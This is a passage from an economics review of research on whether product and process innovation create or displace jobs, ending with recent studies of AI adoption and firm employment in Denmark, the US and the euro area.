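The results hardly changed when Harrison and colleagues added how much firms learned from customers and whether they did research continuously as instruments. They also deliberately tried a doubtful set of instruments that included better quality, which probably goes with higher prices, and larger market share, which probably goes with lower prices. A statistical test rejected that set for manufacturers in Germany and Spain, so the test has some power to detect bad instruments. This makes it more reassuring that the preferred instruments passed.

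Hall and colleagues show that the instrument cannot remove a price difference that all new products share, so the estimate of β still measures labour per euro, not per unit. If new products are generally priced 15% higher than old ones, an estimate of one means that they take 15% more labour per unit.

### What the estimates show

Harrison and colleagues obtained the following estimates for manufacturing, with standard errors in brackets. Each true value probably lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

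| Country | General trend (α0) | Process innovation only (α1) | New products (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −3.52 (0.78) | −1.31 (1.57) | 0.98 (0.06) |
| Germany | −6.95 (1.36) | −6.19 (2.92) | 1.01 (0.07) |
| Spain | −6.11 (0.90) | 2.46 (1.78) | 1.02 (0.04) |
| United Kingdom | −6.30 (0.85) | −3.51 (1.86) | 0.99 (0.05) |

In Germany, a manufacturer that did not innovate needed about 7% fewer workers in 2000 than in 1998 to make the same output. One that had changed only its processes needed a further 6.2% fewer, or about 13% in total. If new products added 10% to a firm's sales, they added 10.1% to its employment. Putting these estimates together with the growth in sales roughly reproduces what happened to jobs in each group:

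| Germany, manufacturing, % | Non-innovators | Process innovation only | Product innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trend | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Process innovation | – | −6.2 | – |
| Sales of old products | +9.7 | +19.3 | −18.3 |
| Sales of new products | – | – | +34.8 |
| Sum | +2.7 | +6.1 | +9.5 |
| Actual employment growth | +2.4 | +6.0 | +8.9 |

The process innovators lost more jobs to efficiency than the non-innovators did, but their sales grew twice as fast, which more than made up for it.

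Only the German estimate of α1 is clearly different from zero, and the true displacement there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 12%. The British estimate is borderline. The French and Spanish estimates could easily be due to chance, although the Spanish one, taken literally, would mean new processes raised the labour requirement. The average of the four, with more weight on the more precise estimates, is a displacement of about 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.9.

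In services, α1 was not significant in any country. The standard errors were above three, so the French estimate, for example, is compatible with a displacement of 8%. Fewer service firms innovate, and the available price data are cruder. The estimates of β ranged from 0.92 in Germany to 1.16 in France, and again none differed significantly from one at the 5% level.

### Displacement that lower prices hide

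The model's main weakness is that the surveys do not include the prices each firm charges. Harrison and colleagues had to use industry average prices, so they could not see when an innovator cut its own price.

Suppose a firm starts using 10% less of every input and passes on half the saving by cutting its price 5%. If η is one, it sells about 5% more units. It needs 10% fewer workers per unit but makes 5% more units, so employment falls by 5%. Its revenue is unchanged, so if the industry's prices are unchanged too, its output also appears unchanged. A researcher would conclude that the new method displaced 5% of the workers, when the true figure is 10%.

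If the firm passes on the whole saving, it sells 10% more and keeps all its workers. Revenue and staff both stay the same, so the method seems to have saved no labour at all. In general, as Harrison and colleagues show, the regression recovers only

(1 − τ) × α1

where τ is pass-through. If German firms passed on half of their savings, the true displacement was about 12%, not 6%. The understatement is smaller if many firms cut prices together, because the industry average then falls too.

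The formula applies to methods that save on every input. If a method saves only labour, and labour is 30% of costs, even full pass-through hides only 30% of the displacement. So if the new methods saved mainly labour, price cuts alone cannot easily explain an estimate near zero. Nor can they easily explain the positive Spanish estimate, because with τ between zero and one they can shrink a negative coefficient but not reverse its sign.

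Harrison and colleagues indirectly check whether lower prices increased sales. In Germany, process innovators' sales grew 9.6 percentage points more than those of non-innovators, and their estimated efficiency gain was 6.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second, and doing the same for France and the United Kingdom, gives an average η of about 1.4 to 1.5, which would be enough for price cuts to protect jobs.

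This treats the estimated efficiency gain as the price cut, but by their own formula the estimate is the part of the gain that firms did not pass on. If the German firms passed on half of their savings, η would have to be about 2.6 to explain the extra sales, or about 5.7 if they passed on a quarter. Some of the extra sales may also have led firms to adopt the new process rather than resulting from it.

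### Where the new jobs came from

Harrison and colleagues weight each effect by the share of firms it applies to. This shows how much each source contributed to job growth across manufacturing. The figures are percentage points of employment growth over two years.

| Source | France | Germany | Spain | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General productivity trend | −1.9 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
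| Process innovation only | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sales of firms without new products | +4.8 | +6.0 | +12.2 | +9.0 |
| Sales of product innovators, old and new products | +5.5 | +8.0 | +7.4 | +4.8 |
| Total | +8.3 | +5.9 | +14.2 | +6.6 |

Process innovation has little effect on total employment, partly because only 7% to 12% of manufacturers had changed their processes without launching a new product. In Germany, it displaced 6.2% of jobs in a tenth of firms, which lowered the total by 0.6 percentage points.

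The general productivity trend removed far more jobs than process innovation did, though better methods probably account for some of those losses. Harrison and colleagues note that the trend includes learning and the spread of earlier innovations. If a factory installed robots in 1996 and learned to run them with fewer people in 1999, the resulting job losses would count towards the trend. The figure for process innovation therefore covers only the immediate effect of methods that were new to the firm in the survey years.

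Product innovators were a minority of manufacturers in every country, but in France and Germany they contributed more to employment growth than rising sales at firms without new products. In services, where fewer firms innovate, rising sales at firms without new products were the larger source of jobs in three of the four countries.

Some of the product innovators' gains came from competitors. The surveys cannot show how much, because nobody knows what each firm would have sold without the new products. Harrison and colleagues assume that product innovators' sales and other firms' sales would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In the United Kingdom, product innovators' total sales grew by 16.8% and other manufacturers' sales by 12.6%. If the new products did not expand the market at all, both groups' sales would have grown by about 13.9% without them. In that case, the innovators took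 2.9 percentage points of their growth from other firms, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the net jobs they created.

By this method, business stealing accounts for 20–30% of product innovators' net job gains in manufacturing, and Harrison and colleagues put the maximum at a third. Their figures for services in France and Germany are slightly higher, at 36% and 37%. If the new products instead expanded the market by 30% of the underlying growth in sales, business stealing in manufacturing would almost disappear. Harrison and colleagues chose 30% as an illustration because they had no reliable estimate.

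The maximum also depends on the assumption of equal growth. Harrison and colleagues consider it possible that firms launched new products because demand for their old ones was falling. If so, those firms would have grown more slowly than the rest without the new products, and more of their actual growth must have come from competitors. For instance, if the British innovators would have grown by only 10% without new products, they took nearly seven percentage points from other firms instead of three.

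The data also leave out firms that opened or closed between 1998 and 2000. If an innovator drove a competitor out of business, the competitor's lost jobs don't appear in the figures, so losses from business stealing could be larger than reported. Jobs at start-ups are missing too. The four economies were growing quickly, which made it easier for higher sales to offset displacement than it would be in a recession.

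### Italy, China and Latin America

Hall and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the model on nearly 9,500 Italian manufacturers and found no significant displacement from process innovation. They take this as bad news because the same estimate measures both displacement and productivity gains. A new method that does not reduce the labour needed for a given output does not raise output per worker either. They conclude that innovation contributed almost nothing to Italy's productivity growth between 1995 and 2003.

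The Italian study also had prices only for whole industries, not for individual firms. If Italian firms became more efficient and passed most of the saving on to buyers, the model would show little displacement and little productivity growth, even though both had occurred. The result could therefore reflect either new methods that achieved little or strong price competition.

Hou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Does innovation stimulate employment? Evidence from China, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, compared Chinese manufacturers in 1999–2006 with European firms in 2002–2004. Process innovation had no significant effect on employment. General efficiency gains tended to reduce it, while new products created more jobs than they displaced. The net effect of new products was similar in China and Europe, despite large differences between their economies.

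Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno (2023), in *The Role of Innovation in Employment Growth, Skills Demand, and Wages*, found an exception in Ecuador, where process innovation displaced labour between 2009 and 2011. New products took more labour to make than old ones (β was above one), and they added jobs overall even though firms lost some sales of their old products. New products also shifted employment towards more highly skilled workers, while process innovation had the opposite effect.

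The Ecuadorian study added new marketing methods to the model and found that these increased employment. Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno suggest that better marketing let firms charge more for new products and use the profits to hire. They also cite Cirera and Sabetti, who found that in low- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, product innovation raised employment but process innovation had no effect. Job gains from new products are therefore much more consistent across countries than job losses from new processes.

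### A larger European sample

Small samples could explain why so many studies find no clear displacement. In *Innovation, Creative Destruction and Structural Change*, Dachs, Hud and colleagues (2016) used about 360,000 observations from 26 European countries between 1998 and 2010. They estimated that process innovation displaced about 1.2% of workers over two years in low-tech manufacturing, which was statistically significant, and 1.0% in high-tech manufacturing, which was not. Both estimates are close to the average of the four earlier ones. They found no significant effect in services.

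Dachs and colleagues also studied organisational innovations, such as teamwork, fewer layers of management and outsourcing. These reduced employment at a given output by 2.1% in low-tech manufacturing and 1.5% in high-tech manufacturing, more than new production processes did. The current Oslo Manual counts many such changes as business process innovations, so newer surveys may show larger displacement because the category is wider. Outsourcing may also have moved some jobs to other firms instead of eliminating them.

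The estimate of β was close to one almost everywhere. Dachs and colleagues tested it in 64 combinations of industry and economic conditions, and in 56 of them it did not differ significantly from one. The main exception was wholesale trade, where new products and services needed less labour. How many jobs an industry gains from innovation, compared with other industries, therefore depends mainly on how many of its firms launch products and how well those products sell. In telecommunications during booms, new products and services added more than 30% to employment in two years, but firms in that industry also lost the most jobs from falling sales of old ones.

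### Booms and recessions

Dachs and colleagues grouped their data by the state of each country's economy. In an upturn, growth is positive and rising, and a boom is the last such period before growth slows. In a downturn, growth is slowing but still positive, and in a recession the economy shrinks. The table shows contributions to employment growth in high-tech manufacturing, in percentage points over two years. The net figures may not match exactly because of rounding.

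| Phase | Product innovators: new products | Product innovators: old products | Product innovators: net | Firms without new products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn | +14.8 | −10.7 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Boom | +17.6 | −9.1 | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| Downturn | +15.3 | −9.8 | +5.5 | +5.7 |
| Recession | +15.9 | −20.2 | −4.4 | −6.6 |

New products supported nearly as many jobs in recessions as at other times, but the net effect turned negative because sales of old products collapsed. Firms that had launched nothing also sold less, so the new products did not cause all of that loss. In services, product innovators still made a small positive contribution of 0.2 to 0.3 points during recessions.

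The general productivity trend normally reduces employment in high-tech manufacturing, but in recessions it added 6.9 points, which means that firms employed more people for a given output than before. They had probably kept staff they temporarily did not need. The model's assumption that employment moves in step with output can therefore fail over two or three years.

The table cannot show whether an individual product innovator coped better with a recession, because the contributions depend on how many firms are in each group. Using data on manufacturers up to 2014, Peters, Dachs and colleagues found in *Employment and innovation in recessions* (2022) that product innovators lost significantly fewer jobs in recessions than other firms, because new products replaced some of the lost sales of old ones. This held only for small and medium-sized firms.

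Peters and colleagues also found that process and organisational innovations displaced labour mainly in upturns and downturns, rather than in booms or recessions. In booms, firms may introduce new processes mostly to produce more, which firms in the Spanish survey gave as an aim more often than saving labour. In recessions, a firm with more staff than it needs may delay cutting jobs after it adopts a better method, so a survey covering three years could miss some of the eventual job losses.

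## What other studies find, and why they disagree

Studies that use the Harrison model mostly find that new products add jobs. Their estimates for new processes vary, but center on a small job loss when output is held constant. Results vary more among studies that use other methods. Some find that process innovation creates more jobs than product innovation, and a few find that new products reduce employment.

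Hötte and colleagues reviewed 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021 and sorted them by their conclusions. Twelve of the studies that used innovation as their measure of technology tested whether it replaced labour. Three found that it did, seven found that it depended on the type of innovation or firm, and two found that it did not. Studies of robots agreed far more, with 13 out of 15 finding that robots replaced labour. Of the 13 innovation studies that reported a net effect on employment, six found a gain, seven had mixed or weak results, and none found a loss.

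### What a count of studies can show

These counts are evidence against the idea that innovation usually reduces employment, at least in the settings researchers have studied, which are mostly individual firms. They don't measure how large the effects are. Hötte and colleagues did not compare effect sizes because the studies' designs differed too much, so a small, imprecise study counts as much as a large one.

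Counting significant results can also make studies seem to disagree when they do not. Suppose process innovation displaces 2% of workers, and ten surveys each measure this with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the surveys would find a statistically significant loss. Someone who counted them would conclude that most of the evidence was against displacement, although the average of all ten estimates would clearly show a loss.

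The categories are also a problem, because a study that finds job losses from new processes and gains from new products can be classed as "depends" even though it fits the usual view. One of the two studies that Hötte and colleagues list as finding no replacement, by Calvino and Virgillito, is a literature review and adds no new data. Hötte and colleagues also do not include Harrison and colleagues, possibly because their search found only papers with a word beginning "technolog" in the title, abstract or keywords.

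### Pooling the estimates

Ugur, Awaworyi and Solomon (2016) pooled 567 estimates from 35 studies in a meta-analysis, *Technological innovation and employment in derived labour demand models*, and found that innovation had a positive but small effect on employment. Most of these studies allowed for wages, capital and output.

Because the studies used different units, the researchers converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely innovation and employment move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, once other factors are taken into account. It cannot be converted into a number of jobs. *Innovation, technology adoption and employment* (Ugur, 2020) gives the median across studies as 0.036. At that value, innovation accounts for only about 0.13% of the variation in employment that the other factors leave unexplained.

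Ugur and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. If researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, imprecise estimates are published mainly when they are large, so meta-analysts check whether imprecise studies report larger effects. Here the bias favoured the view that process innovation destroys jobs and product innovation creates them. After the researchers corrected for it, the effects of the two kinds of innovation no longer matched that view. This is a serious reason to doubt the usual ranking, though many of the pooled studies measured innovation by spending on research and development (R&D), which does not separate product from process innovation. Ugur adds that the difference between the two is clearer in less developed countries.

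*The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (Arenas Díaz, Guerrero and Heijs, 2024), a newer meta-analysis, covers 313 estimates from 27 studies, all of which use the Harrison model. The relative labour requirement of new products, β, averaged 0.95, close to the value of one found by Harrison and colleagues. Process innovation displaced 0.86% of workers on average, but the estimates ranged from a 12.5% loss to a 26.3% gain.

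Going by the standard errors in the summary table, chance alone would produce about half of the variance in the estimates. The table contains at least one mistake, though, because one standard error is negative, which is impossible. As for the rest of the variance, Arenas Díaz and colleagues found larger losses in developing countries, in manufacturing and in periods that included a crisis, and smaller losses, or gains, in high-tech sectors and in studies that used an instrument to correct for price differences.

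The result for crisis periods is hard to reconcile with the findings of Peters and colleagues, who found displacement mainly in upturns and downturns rather than recessions. A meta-analysis compares studies from different countries and years, so the crisis studies may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the crisis.

### Studies that test the usual ranking

Lachenmaier and Rottmann (2011), in *Effects of innovation on employment*, followed 1,073 German manufacturers for at least six years each between 1982 and 2002. Every year the firms reported whether they had introduced a new product or a new process. The researchers related each firm's employment to its employment in the two previous years, to its innovations, and to wages and demand in its industry.

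Neither kind of innovation measurably affected employment in the year the firm introduced it. One year later, a process innovation had raised employment by about 2.4% and a product innovation by about 1.6%. Most of that gain lasted into the second year, when a further effect brought the totals to roughly 3.4% and 2.6%.

This is good evidence that new processes were associated with job growth at these firms, but much weaker evidence that they created more jobs than new products did. Each two-year total has a standard error of around one percentage point, which is larger than the gap between the two totals. The process effects were jointly significant and the product effects were not, but that does not mean the two differ significantly.

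The ranking also depended on the kind of product and the period. When Lachenmaier and Rottmann looked only at products for which the firm had applied for a patent, employment was about 23% higher in the same year. The new product alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and firms may be more likely to patent when they are about to expand. The employment gains from new products in general shrank over the two decades and had almost vanished by the end.

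Cozzarin (2016) found a sharper reversal among manufacturers. According to Hötte and colleagues, process innovation increased employment, product innovation reduced it, and advanced manufacturing technologies had no effect. Product innovation also tended to go with lower productivity. If a firm has fewer workers and each produces less, its output must have fallen, so the new products may have sold badly or the firms may already have been in trouble.

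Other studies support the usual ranking. Van Reenen (1997) matched firms listed on the London Stock Exchange with records of major British innovations between 1976 and 1982. Lachenmaier and Rottmann report that he found a positive effect of product innovation on employment, after allowing for permanent differences between firms and for the possibility that employment affects innovation. Hötte and colleagues call this result insignificant in one place and positive in another, and they found no strong evidence in his study that process innovation cut jobs. Because he studied only listed firms and major innovations, his results may not apply to small firms or gradual improvements.

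Vivarelli and two co-authors (1996) found that innovation displaced labour in Italian manufacturing because process innovation dominated there. Product innovation was linked to more jobs only in sectors that did a lot of design and engineering and introduced many new products. Cirillo (2017) also found that process innovation reduced employment in European industries, and that demand and jobs grew faster in industries where more firms launched new products. Kwon and colleagues (2015) found that process innovation reduced employment at firm level, but found no such effect for product innovation. Hötte and colleagues do not give the size of any of these effects.

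### Whether output can change

Some of these results conflict only because researchers asked different questions. The Harrison model estimates how many workers a new process displaces at a given output. Lachenmaier and Rottmann let the firm's output change, so their estimates include any jobs that come from selling more.

In *Industrial Innovation, Labour Productivity, Sales and Employment*, Woltjer, van Galen and Logatcheva (2019) used 8,210 survey responses from Dutch manufacturers between 2002 and 2010 to estimate separately how innovation was related to output per worker, sales and employment in the same firms. The table compares innovators with similar firms that did not innovate.

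| Firms that introduced | Output per worker | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New processes only | +2.4% | +5.3% | +2.9% |
| New products only | +0.7% | +2.7% | +2.0% |
| Both | +2.4% | +4.9% | +2.5% |

For the firms in the top row, a study that held output fixed would find a job loss of about 2.4%, while a study that let output grow would find a gain of 2.9%. Both findings would be correct. Process innovators again gained slightly more jobs than product innovators, but the difference is again too small to be statistically reliable.

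Woltjer and colleagues also had only industry prices, so their figures understate the gains in both productivity and output. These errors cancel out in the employment figure. If process innovators passed on half of their savings to customers, output per worker rose by about 4.8% and output by about 7.7%, so employment still rose by 2.9%.

The effect of new products on jobs also depends on whether they raise sales more than productivity. Woltjer and colleagues found that an extra 10 percentage points of new products in a firm's sales went with 1.3% higher total sales and 0.7% higher output per worker, and so with about 0.7% more jobs. In an earlier Dutch survey, Klomp and Van Leeuwen (2001) found that sales of new products raised productivity more than they raised total sales, so employment fell. That loss was only just significant at the 10% level, and Woltjer and colleagues suspect it came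 from how the equations were set up.

Whether a study lets output change explains only part of the disagreement. Most of the studies in Ugur and colleagues' meta-analysis held output fixed, yet the average effect on employment was positive. One reason may be that they measured innovation by R&D spending, which, as Barbieri and colleagues point out, is associated mainly with new products. Studies that use this measure therefore tend to make innovation look better for jobs than studies that include purchases of new machinery.

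### What counts as an innovation

In a study of 16 German industries, Zimmermann (1991) found that technological progress contributed to the fall in employment in 1980. But Lachenmaier and Rottmann note that the survey question was specifically about labour-saving progress. They also report that the displacement Peters found in Germany came mainly from process innovations meant to rationalise production. Surveys that cover any new process also include changes that improve quality or save energy, so they will normally show less displacement.

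Most surveys record only whether a firm changed a process, not how much. A firm that automates its whole factory gives the same answer as one that replaces a single machine, so the estimated effect is an average over very different changes. Wrong answers also bias the estimate towards zero. Suppose a new process displaces 5% of workers, but one in five innovators says it did not innovate and one in five other firms says it did. If the two groups are the same size, the measured loss is only 3%.

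Such mistakes can explain many of the weak results for process innovation, but they would not by themselves make a job loss look like a gain, so they don't explain the positive effects in Germany and the Netherlands. The comparison with product innovation is less certain, because the Harrison model measures new products by their sales but records only whether a firm introduced a new process. The product results may be more consistent partly because product innovation is measured better.

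The German panel study recorded product and process innovation with a yes or no, and the advantage of new products disappeared. Lachenmaier and Rottmann suggest that this was partly because their survey counted very small product innovations. Similarly, the Dutch researchers found a clear link between new products and productivity when they measured new products' share of sales, but not when they used a yes or no.

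The choice of measure can matter even within one group of firms. Yang and Lin (2008) studied 492 companies on the Taiwan stock exchange between 1999 and 2003. Barbieri and colleagues report that R&D, all patents combined, product patents and process patents each had a positive effect on employment across the whole sample, but that process innovation reduced employment in industries that did little R&D.

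Taghizadeh, Babazadeh Behestani and Arabsheibani (2026), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Employment*, write that economists still do not agree on the best method, and propose combining seven measures of innovation into one index. This may reduce the effect of errors in any single measure, but because the index mixes product and process innovation, it cannot show which creates more jobs.

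### Delays

In the German panel, firms added jobs one and two years after an innovation. A survey that compares employment at the start and end of a two-year period will miss much of this growth if the firm innovated near the end. Woltjer and colleagues cite a study by Triguero, Córcoles and Cuerva (2014) in which process innovation also had a stronger effect in later years than in the year the firm introduced it.

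If a short survey finds no job gains, that is therefore weak evidence that none will follow. Job losses may also be delayed, for instance if a firm waits for people to retire instead of dismissing them. Lachenmaier and Rottmann looked for effects after more than two years and found no significant ones, which suggests that later losses did not cancel the gains in their sample.

Feldmann (2013), as described by Hötte and colleagues, found that more patent applications reduced employment in the short term but that the effect faded over time. Delays may explain this result, but they do not explain why some industry studies find lasting losses. Patents cover products as well as processes, so Feldmann's result does not show which caused the initial loss.

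### Growing firms may innovate more

As with robots, firms that expect more orders may innovate and hire at the same time. In the German panel, firms that innovated every year grew by 2.5% a year on average, while firms that never innovated shrank by 2.3%. The constant innovators were also about ten times as large. These differences alone do not show that innovation caused the growth.

Lachenmaier and Rottmann tested the assumption that firms decide on innovations well before they decide on hiring, and rejected it. They therefore used a firm's innovations from two to four years earlier to predict its current ones, and compared employment with the predicted innovations. This removes the influence of unexpected good news in the current year, but not all the influence of growth that a firm foresaw several years ahead. Process innovation still had a positive effect on employment after this correction,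 which makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of innovators with other firms.

The Dutch results are more open to this objection. Woltjer and colleagues adjusted for industry, year, size, initial productivity and whether a firm sold abroad, but not for the possibility that firms innovated because they expected to grow, which they considered unlikely. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the results were similar but much less certain, because they had to drop 70% of the observations.

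In the raw averages, Dutch product innovators had no noticeable advantage in job growth over firms that did not innovate. The advantage appeared only after the adjustments. More generally, Ugur and colleagues found that simple regressions overstate the effect of innovation on employment, while comparing each firm with itself tends to understate it. Some of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from methods that err in opposite directions.

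### Firms that disappear

The German study left out most of the firms in the original survey because Lachenmaier and Rottmann needed six answers in a row to follow changes over time, and only 1,073 of the 6,817 firms had given them. The Dutch surveys included only firms that existed throughout each survey period. From 2002 to 2010, employment fell by 4.7% in the Dutch sample but by 14.2% in Dutch manufacturing according to official statistics. Closures probably explain part of that gap, but the sample also had too many large firms and none with fewer than ten employees.

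Leaving out firms that closed could bias the estimates either way. The estimates would overstate innovation's effect on jobs if firms closed after an expensive innovation failed, because those lost jobs drop out of the data, and understate it if firms closed because they failed to innovate. The results still show how innovators fared compared with other surviving firms, but not how many jobs innovation added to an industry.

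### Firms, industries and regions

Greenan and Guellec (2000) studied 15,186 French manufacturers between 1986 and 1990. Firms that innovated in processes or products created more jobs than other firms. However, Barbieri and colleagues report that at industry level, innovation reduced employment overall and only product innovation created jobs.

In the French study, process innovation went with job growth at the firms that introduced it but not in their industries. The study is often cited as showing that process innovation created more jobs than product innovation within firms and fewer within industries. The industry ranking is clear, but Lachenmaier and Rottmann report the firm ranking both ways, saying once that new products had the larger effect and once that new processes did.

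Business stealing would explain this, as it does for robots, where adopters gained jobs and their competitors lost them. It would also explain why Cirillo found job losses from process innovation in European industries while the German and Dutch firm studies found gains. Some researchers try to deal with business stealing by holding an innovator's own sales fixed. Piva and Vivarelli (2005) did this for 575 Italian manufacturers and still found that innovative investment had a small positive effect on employment. But holding sales fixed only removes the jobs an innovator gains by selling more, and does not count the jobs its competitors lose.

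Competitors do not always lose jobs when a firm innovates, so the French pattern need not hold everywhere. Fung (2006) found that when American banks patented new processes, demand for labour also rose at banks that had not innovated. Those banks may have learned from the innovators or gained from a growing market.

Industry studies can also be misleading. If imports are already shrinking an industry, its firms may adopt labour-saving methods to survive, and researchers may then blame those methods for job losses that imports caused. The losses that Cirillo and the French study found therefore do not prove that process innovation reduces employment in an industry, but they are a strong reason not to add up the gains of individual firms.

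The evidence that product innovation creates jobs is stronger, since both the French study and Cirillo found this effect at industry level. Capello and Lenzi (2013) also found faster job growth in European regions where more firms launched new products, provided the region had many blue-collar workers. In regions with few such workers, the effect could be negative. One region or industry may also gain jobs at the expense of others.

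## Artificial intelligence as a process innovation and as a product innovation

Artificial intelligence, like a robot, can be a process innovation in one firm and a product innovation in another. In *New Technologies and Employment* (2025), Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give the example of a new algorithm. The algorithm is a product innovation for the company that develops it, and that company may hire data scientists to work on it. It is a process innovation for a bank that uses it to do the work of clerks.

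The bank needs less labour for the same output, so its employment rises only if lower prices or better service bring in enough extra business. The developer gains jobs, but its customers' spending limits how many, as it does for a machine-maker. A third kind of firm pays for access to a developer's model and builds a new product on it, such as a service that drafts contracts. Its employment depends on β, the labour needed per euro of new-product sales relative to old-product sales, and on how many customers the new product takes from the firm's older services.

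Most studies of AI adoption record only whether a firm uses AI or how much it spends on it, so they do not separate process innovation from product innovation.

### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

The most detailed evidence of job losses comes from economists at Denmark's central bank. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combined an official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Because adopters were larger to begin with, the researchers measured how far each firm's later employment departed from its 2021–2022 trend instead of comparing staff numbers directly.

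Relative to non-adopters, employment at AI adopters was about 6% below its expected path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment was about 15% below the expected path. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

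A firm can fall 11% below its expected employment path while still adding staff. If its workforce had been growing by 5% a year and growth slowed to 1%, after three years it would employ 11% fewer people than expected but 3% more than at the start.

The result is surprising, because a firm that becomes more efficient can usually win customers from its rivals, and firms that adopted robots mostly grew. One possible reason is that many adopters had no savings to pass on to customers, since about half said AI had not yet been profitable. Some may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The same business strategy may have led a firm both to adopt AI and to hire less.

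The method is also sensitive to the years used for the trend. If adopters grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 and then returned to normal, they would fall steadily further below the projected path even if AI had no effect. This is somewhat less likely given another Danish study. *Who Adopts AI?*, by Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, found that adoption depended mainly on a firm's capacities, such as its size, digital infrastructure and educated workforce, rather than on its performance. In *Prompting Change* (2026), an earlier version of the central bank study, the gap after two years was about 8%. It grew to 14% when the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size and pay, so differences in those characteristics do not explain it.

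AI adoption had no visible effect on employment in Denmark as a whole, because the small adopters employ too few people. Employment did fall in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

The earlier version also found that employment developed well at firms that never adopted AI. Some of these firms may have hired people who would otherwise have gone to adopters. Each such hire adds a worker to one group and keeps one out of the other, which widens the gap between them without changing total employment.

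### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 90% of executives reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. About 69% of the firms used AI. The survey covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which similarly found almost no effect of chatbots on employment or earnings in Denmark up to 2024.

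Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| | Output per worker | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% | +0.8% |
| United States | +2.3% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| United Kingdom | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.5% |

Employment growth is roughly output growth minus growth in output per worker, so output would have to grow by 1.4% to keep the number of jobs the same. On average, executives expect a little over half that growth. British executives expect nearly as large a productivity gain as American ones but less than half as much extra output, so they expect more job losses.

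Under the earlier condition for methods that save only labour, employment rises if s_L × τ × η is above one. The executives' answers would imply a value of about 0.6 if all the extra output came from lower prices.

These averages are rough. Executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted every expected fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, whether the executive had 6% or 30% in mind. The survey also leaves out jobs at firms that do not exist yet and jobs created when customers spend their savings elsewhere. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

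British executives who expected job cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which is also how the Danish gap arose. But executives at larger firms expected bigger losses, while in Denmark only smaller adopters fell behind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and also found that larger companies were the ones expecting cuts. Large firms may take longer to reorganise, in which case the Danish data end too early to show their response.

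### American firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied American firms and found the opposite of the Danish result. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens used data from their employers, Ramp, which processes card and bill payments for companies, and Revelio Labs, which estimates companies' staff numbers from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 firms, and the study counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

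The researchers ranked adopters by AI spending per employee. Over the two years after adoption, employment in the top third was 10.2% higher than in similar heavy spenders that had not yet adopted, and entry-level employment was 12.0% higher. The other two thirds of adopters showed no significant change. When sectors were analyzed separately, only heavy spenders in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, had a statistically significant gain.

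These heavy spenders may have been using AI mainly in the products they sell, rather than to do existing work. The spending data include rented computing power and payments for direct access to AI models. A start-up that sells an AI writing app has to pay for these whenever customers use the app, so it would appear as a heavy adopter even if its own staff never used AI. Its new jobs would come from a product innovation. Kharazian and colleagues mention new business lines as one possible explanation for the growth, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

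The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and spent about $34 a month per employee in the first three months, or about $900 a month for a firm of that size. After 18 months, their employment was 32% higher than in the comparison group. It seems more likely that growing companies bought AI along with everything else they needed than that such a small expense caused all of this growth, though their spending may have risen later.

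### AI in new products and AI in processes

Some studies come closer to separating the two uses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) of the European Central Bank analysed a survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms. Firms that used AI were no more or less likely than others to be adding staff, but heavy users were about 4% more likely. The gains came from firms that used AI for research, development and innovation. Firms that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15% of AI users gave this as a reason.

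This is what we would expect from the distinction between product and process innovation, although research and development can also lead to new processes. The comparison accounted for changes in each firm's sales and profits, so sales growth alone should not explain the difference. However, it compares different firms at one point in time. A firm in trouble is more likely to want to cut labour costs, and might have laid people off even without AI.

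Earlier American evidence also links AI to new products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina and three co-authors measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workers who listed AI skills on their résumés. According to Kharazian and colleagues, firms that invested more grew faster in both sales and employment. Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, report that Babina and her co-authors found more product innovation at these firms but no link between AI investment and process innovation. Because the measure counts specialists, it is a poor guide to firms that only buy an AI subscription for their existing staff.

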